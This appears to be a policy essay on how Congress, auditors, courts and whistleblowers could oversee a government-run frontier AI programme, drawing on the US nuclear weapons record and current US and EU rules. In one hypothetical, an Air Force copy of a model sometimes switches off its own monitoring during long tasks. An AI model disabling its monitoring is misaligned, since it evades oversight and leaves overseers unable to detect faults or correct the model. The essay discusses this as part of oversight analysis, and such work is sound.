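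The Board needs three of its five members for a quorum, but it fell to two in January 2025, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 had stopped most members from staying on after their terms ended. Another member left in October 2025. The Spokesman-Review reported that month that after a full year without a quorum, the Board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations and could offer only nonbinding advice.

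The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's letter *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned* (April 2026) still listed only one member, Patricia Lee. According to the letter, when government funding lapsed the previous autumn, the agency in charge of the weapons programme sent most of its federal staff home, while its contractors continued their nuclear work and the Board's staff kept inspecting.

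A president can therefore weaken such a board without dismissing anyone, by leaving its seats empty while work continues at the weapons plants.

The second repair was the Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992. The Department of Energy had long argued that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its plants from ordinary hazardous waste law. A federal court in Tennessee rejected that argument in 1984 in a case about the Oak Ridge plant, but the department could still claim immunity from fines. The Supreme Court accepted this claim in 1992 in a case brought by Ohio, and Congress passed the act allowing such fines less than six months later.

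The act also let the Environmental Protection Agency issue orders to other federal departments much as it did to companies. The Department of Energy had to list its mixed waste, which is both chemically hazardous and radioactive, and submit a treatment plan for each site, usually to the state. But the act does not cover purely radioactive material, which the department still regulates at its own sites.

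New Mexico used its powers after a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store in February 2014. Workers had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. In December the state imposed fines of about $54 million on the department and its contractors. The state settled for about $73 million in spending on roads, water systems and other projects. The money came mainly from federal taxpayers, so the fines may have hurt less than they would have hurt a private company. Even so, the state could investigate and penalise a nuclear weapons laboratory, which was more than the NRC or the Safety Board could do.

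### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray. She finds one analogy useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company has similarly great personal power over the release of a model. But voters choose presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse their illegal orders, whereas AI executives answer to their investors.

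Her second contrast is that governments guard their nuclear weapons closely, whereas AI companies make money by getting as many people as possible to use their models. She cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence that a developer may struggle to contain its models even in a test.

Both contrasts are with private companies and would change in a state-run project. The government would not have to sell its model, so it could guard it more like a warhead. But the President would be the one with great power over the model, so oversight would depend heavily on the political checks that Gibbons lists. One of these, an officer's refusal, would be a weaker check if AI systems had replaced many officers.

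#### Private ownership

The government started the atomic project and owned the results, so in 1946 Congress could transfer everything to a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Poneman (2024) pointed out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that with AI, the skilled staff, the intellectual property and most of the investment are in private companies. A government that wanted as much control over AI as the AEC had over atomic energy would have to buy or take that control from those companies.

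Outside scrutiny should be easier for a government AI programme than it was for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In the 1950s nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC or depended on it for data. An AI programme would have critics at companies and universities who could test their own models and notice if the government's claims looked wrong. But they could do little about a secret model they had no access to.

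#### Copying the weights

Inspectors can weigh plutonium and check whether any is missing. International inspectors treat eight kilograms of it as roughly enough for a bomb. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Inspectors of an AI programme would have to rely on records of who had access to the weights and how much data left the building. Chips and data centres are easier to count, but counting them shows only which models a programme could train.

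Copying also makes late enforcement less useful. Washington State can still make the Department of Energy remove waste that Hanford produced in the 1940s, because the waste is still there. Nobody could make it recover a model that had been copied to thousands of computers. Fines after an accident might make the next programme more careful, but they would not undo the release. The power to stop a project before something goes wrong therefore matters more for AI than it did for much of the contamination at Hanford.

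#### Civilian demand

Nuclear power had few willing buyers at first, so the AEC had to persuade utilities to build reactors, and this made it a poor judge of their safety. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that AI, by contrast, had to begin with private companies because only sales to everyone could pay for the data centres, as TBPN Digest (2026) summarised. The government is one of many customers, and AI companies do not need an agency to find them more, so Congress has less reason to make a regulator promote AI. The Department of Energy nevertheless does so through the Genesis Mission.

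The American atomic programme's worst contamination was at the government's own plants, which had no outside regulator, while commercial reactors had to meet licensing rules. That is a reason to regulate state projects more strictly, but it gives little support for regulating companies less. OODA Loop, a technology and security publication, nevertheless treats the AEC as a warning against nationalising AI and recommends light regulation instead. It argues that the agency put weapons ahead of cheap electricity, and the agency did give weapons priority.

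#### The lessons that survive

The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest because it had promised results and also decided whether its own work was safe. An AI agency in the same position would have the same reason to approve a doubtful training run. Congress could separate the testing of models from the department that builds them, as it separated nuclear licensing from research in 1974. If the new regulator covered only companies, the government's own models would fall outside its authority, as the weapons plants did under the 1974 split.

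Civilian control is also weaker protection than the scientists of 1945 hoped. Civilians ran the AEC when it ignored its own advisers on Fermi 1 and allowed waste to build up at Hanford. A fully informed committee in Congress did not prevent this, because its members largely shared the agency's aims. New Mexico was a more useful outside check after the drum burst, because it had no weapons programme to protect and its residents lived near the waste store. AI risks are less tied to one place, so no US state would have such an obvious reason to monitor a federal model.

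LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that for AI, as for nuclear weapons, governing the technology at home is more urgent than building international systems and should come first. The American record supports them, because the government took more than 40 years to accept outside enforcement at its own plants. Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened there from leaking tanks, contaminated creeks and old medical files. A skipped AI safety test leaves no physical trace, so later investigators may find no evidence of it unless the programme was required to keep records.

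## What changes when a programme is military rather than civilian?

American civilian agencies must keep some records of how they test and use AI, but most of those rules stop applying once a model becomes part of a national security system, such as one for intelligence or military command. If the Department of Health and Human Services, the Pentagon and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) each trained the same frontier model, none would need permission from outside the executive branch to start. They would differ in what they had to document, which uses needed approval and how many members of Congress found out.

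### Civilian agencies

Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set the main rules in the 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. They cover AI that an agency develops, buys or uses, and AI that others develop for it. The strictest duties concern "high-impact" AI, which could significantly affect people once it is in use. The agency must manage the risks, and stop using the system if it cannot reduce them enough. If it waives a required practice, it must publish the waiver and the reason, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

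These duties barely affect training. The health department could train a model, discover that it helps users design a pathogen, and keep the weights without breaching M-25-21, because its risk rules apply to deployment. The memorandum also exempts AI used in basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop a particular application for the agency.

M-25-21 does not cover AI while it is a component of a national security system. M-25-22, OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI, has the same exclusion. The Biden administration's versions did too, according to Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements* (2025). The exclusion depends on the system, not the agency. The memoranda cover a Pentagon model that processes payroll, because the legal definition of a national security system leaves out routine administrative systems. They do not cover a health department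 model on a classified network.

It is harder to determine whether M-25-21 covers models from contractor-operated laboratories. The definition of "agency" does not include these laboratories, even those that do national defence research. A model that the Department of Energy commissioned from a laboratory would still count as AI developed on the department's behalf, but a laboratory could more plausibly argue that M-25-21 does not cover a model from its own research programme.

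### National security systems after June 2026

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 and a framework for AI in national security systems. The framework prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It required tests, risk assessments and human oversight for other high-impact uses. Like M-25-21, it mainly regulated how agencies used AI, not how they trained it.

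Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The phrase most naturally includes the framework. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that NSPM-11 gives agencies little information on how to protect civil liberties. NSPM-11 forbids using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, but officials can no longer check a proposed use against the framework's list.

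Trump gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days to write a new policy for these systems. He also ordered a classified annex, and both were due by 3 September. No public version of the policy was known by early December.

Under NSPM-11, agencies may also build models themselves when commercial ones do not meet their security or mission needs, and should share them across the national security agencies where possible. Trump ordered plans for secure AI computing facilities and an AI test range, as well as common testing methods. A state-run project would need all of these, but NSPM-11 sets no conditions for starting or stopping a training run. It also directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable a model or materially alter it without their approval. The Pentagon had raised this concern about Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude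 for two purposes.

The CIA would have to follow NSPM-11 and older rules on personal data. Executive Order 12333 (1981) and guidelines approved by the Attorney General limit how intelligence agencies collect, keep and search information about Americans. These rules may prevent an agency from training a model on intercepted messages. They also apply to the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA). A supplier can also restrict intelligence agencies' use of its services by contract. According to Tillipman, OpenAI says the Pentagon agreed that its intelligence agencies would not use the company's services without a new agreement.

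### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, comes closer to a licence for development. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected.

The Department of Defense's current policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers design and development as well as use. Most autonomous weapons need approval from the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development begins. Before the weapon enters service, the policy chief and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, this time with the acquisition chief. Some defensive weapons are exempt from these reviews, including those that shoot down incoming missiles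 under human supervision.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. A general-purpose model in training is not a weapon, so the Pentagon could train one without this review. It would need approval to build a drone that used the model to choose its own targets, but not to build an agent that used the same model to break into foreign networks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that it is also unclear how the directive classifies AI agents that help commanders plan attacks.

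Weapons must let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon has never defined this phrase precisely, and American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had needed the review. The Pentagon later declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders do not know whether or how often it has refused approval.

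NSPM-11 required an updated directive by 3 September 2026. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to warn about the risks of a rapid revision and ask how the Pentagon would offset any cuts to testing or human judgment. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 version as the rule, and no replacement was publicly known by early December.

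For AI that is not part of an autonomous weapon, the Pentagon relies on weaker guidance. In 2021 it issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI, which cover oversight, testing and monitoring. The memo is not binding, so a project manager can ignore it without breaking any rule. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that GAO surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

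The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new version. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. The department says a person is still involved in every critical decision. The doctrine governs how commanders use AI and does not limit what engineers may build.

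### What Congress has required

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year to set policy for the armed forces. The act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it acquires, including the model weights, and to apply them to contractors. It also creates a team to assess the department's models and a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. The committee consists of Pentagon officials and can only advise, so it could recommend a rule for dangerous training runs but could not stop such a run itself.

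Other provisions help Congress monitor Directive 3000.09. The 2024 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act requires regular reports on lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of waivers. The committees should therefore know more about the reviews than the public.

The defence bill for fiscal year 2027 could go further. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Another section of the Senate committee's bill would authorise a military command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line and authority over operational tests. The command seeking the weapons would therefore also help decide whether they work. National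 Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* cautioned in the autumn that this section might not survive in the final act.

Hegseth is already planning a similar command and wants it partly operational by October 2027. In a memo of 30 November, his project leaders wrote that he can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The President can also set up the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, although its commander would need Senate confirmation.

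| Rule | Who must follow it | Effect on development | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Agencies, outside national security systems | Covers AI in development but has no test for a training run | Risk controls for high-impact uses |
| NSPM-11 | Military, intelligence and other national security agencies | Allows in-house models; orders common testing methods | Use must be lawful; no detailed policy is public |
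| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon | Approval before formal development of most autonomous weapons | Second approval before the weapon enters service |
| Defence authorisation acts | Pentagon | Security rules for acquired models; advice on advanced AI | Reports on autonomous weapons and waivers |
| Rules on Americans' data | Intelligence agencies | Limit some training data | Limit searches and sharing |

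### The European exemption

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems that are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies equally to an army, a ministry and a private contractor. The article also preserves member states' powers over national security.

The exemption ends if the purpose changes. Suppose a European army builds a system that recognises people in drone footage, and the police later borrow it to look for burglary suspects. Ordinary policing does not count as national security, so the Act would apply to the police's use, even if it were temporary. The Act's preamble makes the body that uses the system responsible for its compliance, unless the system already complies. Compliance could be difficult, because the Act requires detailed documentation for many police systems, and the army may have classified its records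 or never kept them.

A company that sells one system to both the army and the police must make it comply with the EU AI Act from the start, though the army's use of it for defence is exempt. An army that buys a civilian system and uses it only for defence is also exempt.

Article 2(3) refers to AI systems, but the Act's duties for frontier developers concern the models inside them. A defence ministry that trained a model only for its own weapons would probably never place it on the market, so those duties would not apply anyway. A company that sold the same base model to a defence ministry and to civilian businesses would have to meet them because of its civilian sales.

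A government cannot escape EU law merely by claiming a national security purpose. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when Britain made telecoms companies give data to its intelligence agencies. However, the Court distinguished duties imposed on companies from measures a state carries out itself. A secret state-run project would be harder to challenge than an order to a private developer.

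### How secrecy limits who is told

American officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls as confidential, secret or top secret if its release could damage national security. Anyone who wants to read it normally needs a security clearance and a work-related reason. Members of Congress need no clearance, although their staff do. Classification therefore keeps a dangerous test result from the public and from most scientists who could check it, but does not by itself keep it from the relevant congressional committees. Officials are not allowed to classify information to hide a crime or an embarrassing mistake, but outsiders can rarely show that they have done so.

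For more sensitive work, a few senior officials, including the secretaries of defence and energy, can create a special access programme. Its managers must approve each person who joins, including those who already have top secret clearance. The Pentagon must notify the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers at least 30 days before starting one, and must report to them every year.

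The Defense Secretary can withhold a programme's details from the annual report if including them would harm national security, but must then give them to the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. These members cannot discuss the programme with most of their colleagues, so they would struggle to win a vote to cut its funding.

Even so, under the law on special access programmes, some members of Congress get advance notice that they might not get about a civilian project. For example, no statute requires the health department to notify a committee and then wait 30 days before training a frontier model.

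Intelligence agencies report to a separate pair of committees, one in each chamber. The President must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Covert action, in which the United States secretly tries to influence events abroad, requires the President's written approval. In extraordinary circumstances, the President can limit notice of it to the "Gang of Eight", about as many members of Congress as knew about the atomic bomb in 1944. The group consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the chairs and senior minority members of the intelligence committees.

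Training a model is not in itself covert action, so the law does not allow the CIA to limit notice to a few congressional leaders merely because it is developing one. If the CIA used the model to run fake accounts during a foreign election, the President could limit notice of that operation. Presidents have also limited notice of programmes that were not covert action. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration told only a few congressional leaders about the NSA's warrantless surveillance, which was intelligence collection. A president could also treat a frontier model as too sensitive for the full committees, and the few members who knew would find it hard to object publicly.

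### One base model, two departments

If the Department of Energy trained a general-purpose science model on an unclassified computer and the Air Force wanted to adapt it to plan air strikes, the current rules would favour the transfer. Under M-25-21, an agency must share custom code and weights with the rest of the government for AI applications in active use. It can refuse if sharing would break a law or contract, or would create an identifiable risk to national security, the public or the agency's own work. NSPM-11 also required the Department of Energy to use the Genesis Mission for national security, and required the defence, energy and intelligence leaders to start joint model exchanges by early October.

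The Department of Energy would decide first, because it holds the weights and judges whether an exception applies. If the energy secretary refused and the Defense Secretary insisted, the White House would settle the dispute, and no independent body could rule on it. The intelligence agencies would have an influential advocate there, because the director of national intelligence also leads the Super Intelligence Force. According to Eastern Eye, the Force is due to report within 120 days of its creation on topics including the government's role in managing AI.

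Few safety rules would apply to a copy of the model's weights once the Air Force had it. M-25-21 would still apply to the original model at the laboratory but not to the copy in the Air Force's planning system, even if the two files were identical. The departments could agree that the Air Force would not put the model in autonomous weapons. However, the Department of Energy could not realistically sue the Pentagon for breaking the agreement, and the White House could tell the Department of Energy to drop the condition.

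If the Air Force trained its copy of a civilian-built model on secret target data, it would have to protect the new weights as secret too, because models can reveal details of their training data. The engineers who built the original might then be unable to examine the adapted model.

This could leave a danger unreported. The two versions share a base, so a fault in one may exist in the other. Suppose Air Force testers found that their version sometimes switched off its own monitoring during long tasks. If they classified the finding, the laboratory might keep offering the original to thousands of scientists without knowing about the fault. An update to the laboratory's model would not automatically repair the Air Force's copy either.

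Directive 3000.09 might never apply, because a planning assistant that proposed targets to officers would probably not count as an autonomous weapon. If the Air Force later put the same weights in a drone that chose its own targets, senior officials would have to review the drone, but it would be too late for them to influence how the Department of Energy had trained the base model.

The two departments could prevent some of these problems by agreeing on terms before training. They could list every copy of the model and who holds it, repeat the safety tests after each adaptation, and clear a few laboratory engineers to see the Air Force's findings. The laboratory could then withdraw or repair its model, even if it could not tell users exactly why.

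### Civilian control or military custody?

Congress chose civilian control of atomic energy in 1946, and there is a similar case for civilian control of AI. A frontier model has far more uses in medicine, science and administration than in combat. A civilian department could let more outside scientists test the model and publish more of the results. Separating the developer from the armed forces would also make it harder for one commander to shape the model's loyalties and then use it to control troops. However, the developer and the armed forces would still answer to the same president.

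Supporters of military custody can point to stronger security, which a civilian department would need years to match. The armed forces also have a clear chain of command, so an investigator can establish who gave an order. A court-martial can punish an officer who disobeyed a lawful order.

A chain of command is less useful for safety because it exists to carry out decisions quickly, while a safety team has to be able to stop them. The Pentagon's recent record is not encouraging. KJZZ reported that the department's Responsible AI division got permission in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. GAO thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest, according to the same report. In May, the department's inspector general found that a senior committee on preventing civilian harm had stopped meeting, Military Times reported.

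The government could have military or intelligence staff guard the data centre while a civilian body decides which models to train and who receives copies. Responsibility for nuclear weapons is already divided in a similar way, with a civilian agency designing and building the warheads and the armed forces holding most of the finished ones. This seems better than giving both jobs to either side, because the main argument for military custody is security, which doesn't require control over training.

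The division may not last. In 1948 President Truman refused to transfer finished atomic bombs to the armed forces, but they wanted the weapons ready for immediate use, and by the late 1960s they held nearly all of them. A military that relied on an AI model would have the same reason to demand its own copy. The civilian body would then have little control over how the armed forces used that copy, although they would still depend on the civilian body to train the next model.

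## How can Congress, auditors and staff see inside a programme?

A civilian body that trained the government's models would answer to the President, so Congress would need its own ways to find out what it was doing. Congress controls federal money and can demand evidence. It also depends on auditors, and on employees who report what they have seen. These checks usually give Congress more access to a state-run laboratory than to a company, but the executive branch has more ways to resist them when it runs the laboratory.

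| Check | What it can obtain from a company under contract | What it can obtain from a state-run laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Spending conditions | Limits on work under the contract | Limits on the whole federal budget of the project |
| Subpoenas and hearings | Documents and sworn testimony | The same, unless the President claims privilege |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Records directly related to most large contracts | Nearly all records, except some intelligence files |
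| Inspector general | Documents, by subpoena | Nearly all records, and interviews with staff |
| Public records law | Only what the agency holds | Any record outside the legal exemptions |

A contractor-operated national laboratory is closer to the right-hand column because the government owns the site and, under the usual contract, most of the records.

### Spending conditions

An authorisation act creates a programme and sets its rules. An appropriations act lets the programme spend, often for a single year. The Antideficiency Act makes it a crime for an official to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided, though there are no known convictions.

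Congress could forbid an agency to spend money on any training run above 10²⁶ operations until an independent evaluator had sent test results to named committees. A state-run laboratory could not easily avoid this restriction, but a company could pay for the run itself and sell the result to the agency. Congress could not let one of its committees make the final decision on whether a run goes ahead, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can overrule the executive only by passing a law. Congress can still require notice and a waiting period before a run starts.

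Donated computing time, such as the time companies have pledged to the Genesis Mission, weakens this control because the Department of Energy can legally accept gifts. A spending condition should therefore cover computing time from any source.

Congress is also better at stopping spending than at forcing it. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid while a lawsuit continued. A president could withhold a safety office's funding in the same way.

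### Subpoenas and hearings

A committee can order a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify under oath. The committee does not have to accept trade secrecy as an excuse, and a company that refuses risks prosecution for contempt of Congress.

Federal officials can withhold information from Congress by citing executive privilege, the President's right to keep some advice and sensitive information confidential. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute officials for contempt of Congress, and it declined to prosecute two serving attorneys general whom the House held in contempt, William Barr in 2019 and Merrick Garland in 2024. A 1978 law lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, but not against officials who withhold information on the executive's behalf.

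The executive can also go to court to try to stop a company from giving Congress evidence. In 1976 AT&T was ready to give a House subcommittee the FBI's requests for warrantless wiretaps, and the Justice Department sued to stop it. The D.C. Circuit told the two branches to negotiate. A department could try the same thing if a contractor agreed to hand over test results for a secret model.

### What the new Congress could do despite a veto

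In *The Congress that could decide AI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Rob Wiblin says Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that a strong one would struggle to survive a veto.

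He suggests four other routes. Congress could pass measures that both parties already support, such as rules to stop the theft of model weights. It could add AI provisions to bills the President would find hard to veto, such as those funding the government. Senators could question or reject nominees for jobs that involve AI, and committees could hold hearings.

The second route seems the most useful for regulating a government programme, because every such programme needs money and most military ones also appear in the annual defence authorisation bill. It may not work, because the president can veto the bill. Trump did so in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within ten days.

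Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. In September 2026 the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier AI testing, as The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported. His party was in the minority, so he could only ask, but from January its committee majorities will be able to issue subpoenas. Wiblin wants companies to state under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have held back embarrassing safety results. Committees could ask the Secretary of Energy the same questions.

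Members of Congress may disagree about what to look for in a programme. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to constrain AI development could form one, and pragmatists in both parties who want to strengthen American leadership could form the other. The pragmatists might fund a large state project generously and ask few questions about it, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did.

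### The Government Accountability Office

Only Congress can remove GAO's head, the Comptroller General. GAO can demand records from federal agencies and sue an agency that refuses. It cannot sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence. It also cannot sue for certain internal records if the President or the budget director certifies that releasing them would seriously impair the government's work.

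GAO's access to companies is narrower. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the Supreme Court held that GAO could not inspect a drug company's research and marketing costs under fixed-price contracts, because those records were not directly related to the contracts. An AI company could similarly argue that GAO may examine its work on an agency's adapted model but not the training of the base model.

Congress has mostly seen the Government Accountability Office (GAO) as a way to speed up AI. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft, would have required GAO to evaluate how well agencies were adopting AI and identify laws that burden innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A committee could instead ask GAO to examine the safety of a federal training run, but GAO could only recommend changes, and its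 reviews often take a year or more.

### Inspectors general and the dismissals of 2025

Inspectors general can start an investigation without a request from Congress. Most can subpoena a contractor's documents but cannot subpoena its employees to testify. The Defense Secretary and the CIA director can block an investigation on national security grounds, but Congress must then be notified.

On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, by the count in Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). A two-sentence email gave "changing priorities" as the reason, and the agencies cut off the inspectors' access to computers and buildings, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Eight of the inspectors sued, including those from the Pentagon and the health department.

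Trump had also fired inspectors general in his first term, citing only a loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons, as Law & Crime reported. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken this law. She refused to reinstate the inspectors general because he could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. She postponed ruling on their remaining claims until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in July 2026.

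A president who wanted to end an investigation of a training run would therefore risk little by ignoring the notice rule. If the president obeyed it, 30 days would give the inspector general time to finish an urgent report and a committee time to hold a hearing.

### Public records

The Freedom of Information Act would apply directly to a state-run laboratory. A journalist could request its safety plans and test results, and sue if it refused, but the laboratory could withhold classified information, a supplier's trade secrets and internal advice. The exemption for internal advice lasts 25 years, so the laboratory could withhold an engineer's memo opposing a training run until it was too late to act on it.

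Under Department of Energy rules, records held by a contractor at a national laboratory are open to requests if the contract makes them government property.

### An engineer finds a dangerous capability

Suppose an engineer tests a half-trained model and finds that it can break into the control systems of water plants without human help. No one has broken a law, and the managers want to continue. The engineer's options depend on the employer. Whoever the employer is, the engineer may share secret information only with people authorised to receive it.

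When a company pays for its own model, federal law gives its engineers no general protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report such a danger to a responsible manager, the state attorney general or a federal authority, but none of these recipients has to tell Congress.

When a company has a government development contract, federal law protects employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" connected with the contract. They may go to a member of Congress, GAO, the inspector general, the official overseeing the contract or a company manager responsible for investigating misconduct. An inspector general who thinks the problem is particularly serious must report it to the agency's head, who has seven days to send the report to Congress. The protection excludes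 work for intelligence agencies. Lawyers could also dispute whether it covers "other transaction" agreements, so these agreements should include it explicitly.

At a contractor-operated national laboratory, the same contractor law applies, with the same route to Congress through the inspector general. The Department of Energy also has a complaint procedure for laboratory staff, which protects employees who refuse to take part in work they reasonably fear could seriously injure the public.

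In a civilian state-run project, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civil servants, who may report concerns to Congress or the inspector general. They may also tell a newspaper if the information is not secret and no statute forbids its release. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to flight security, because only an agency regulation prohibited the disclosure.

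The engineer could also go to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that receives such reports. It has 45 days to assess the warning. If it thinks the engineer is probably right, the head of the engineer's own agency normally has 60 days to investigate and report back. The Special Counsel then sends that report to the President and Congress. This can take 105 days, by which time the training run may be over.

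The 1989 act does not cover intelligence agencies. An employee of one can take an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. To contact the committees directly, the employee must first notify the agency's head and get instructions on how to do so securely.

For weeks in 2019, the acting director of national intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it urgent and credible. The head of an agency training a secret model could do the same by arguing that a result from an unfinished model is not an urgent concern.

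Civil servants and contractors' staff face a similar problem with the words "substantial and specific danger". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the harm was. An engineer could easily show that an attack on water plants would be serious. A warning would be most useful while the model was still in a closed data centre, but the law is least certain at that stage because it would be harder to show that an attack was likely or imminent.

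Outside the intelligence agencies, the discovery alone does not oblige anyone to tell Congress. As Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the FRONTIER Act would create some reporting duties, including confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally and notice of safety incidents within 72 hours. The summaries would go to the Department of Commerce. Even if Congress extended that duty to a federal laboratory, the warning would only pass from one department to another, so the law should also require that the relevant committees receive a copy.

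### How safe is it to speak?

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to argue that ordinary whistleblower laws work poorly for AI, because they protect people who report illegal acts and many AI risks are not yet illegal.

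The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of this gap. It would protect current and former staff and independent contractors of AI companies, including those who report that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it, though Wiblin sees some signs that such protections could win a veto-proof majority.

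The bill is about companies, so the government's own engineers would still depend mainly on civil service law for protection. That law lets an agency dismiss most permanent staff only for a cause that will "promote the efficiency of the service", after notice and a chance to respond. The Trump administration has claimed that the Constitution lets it dismiss them without following these rules.

Judge Jesse Furman considered that claim in October in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (2026). The department had dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor for nearly ten years, in an email that cited the President's constitutional powers. Furman ruled against the administration, warning that its argument would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge: ‘Article II’ firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*. The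 ruling comes from only one trial court. A federal appeals court was also due to hear two fired immigration judges' case in the autumn, which could affect federal workers more widely, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*.

Intelligence staff have less job security. In 2026 a federal appeals court stopped the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence from dismissing officers who had worked on diversity programmes, because the agencies had ignored their own rules on reassignment and appeal. But nobody in the case disputed that the officers had no right to keep their jobs, according to Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*.

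An agency can also retaliate by withdrawing an engineer's security clearance. Under *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the board that hears civil servants' appeals cannot decide whether the withdrawal was justified. An engineer on a secret project could therefore have their warning upheld and still be unable to work on the project.

### A joint committee or an expert commission?

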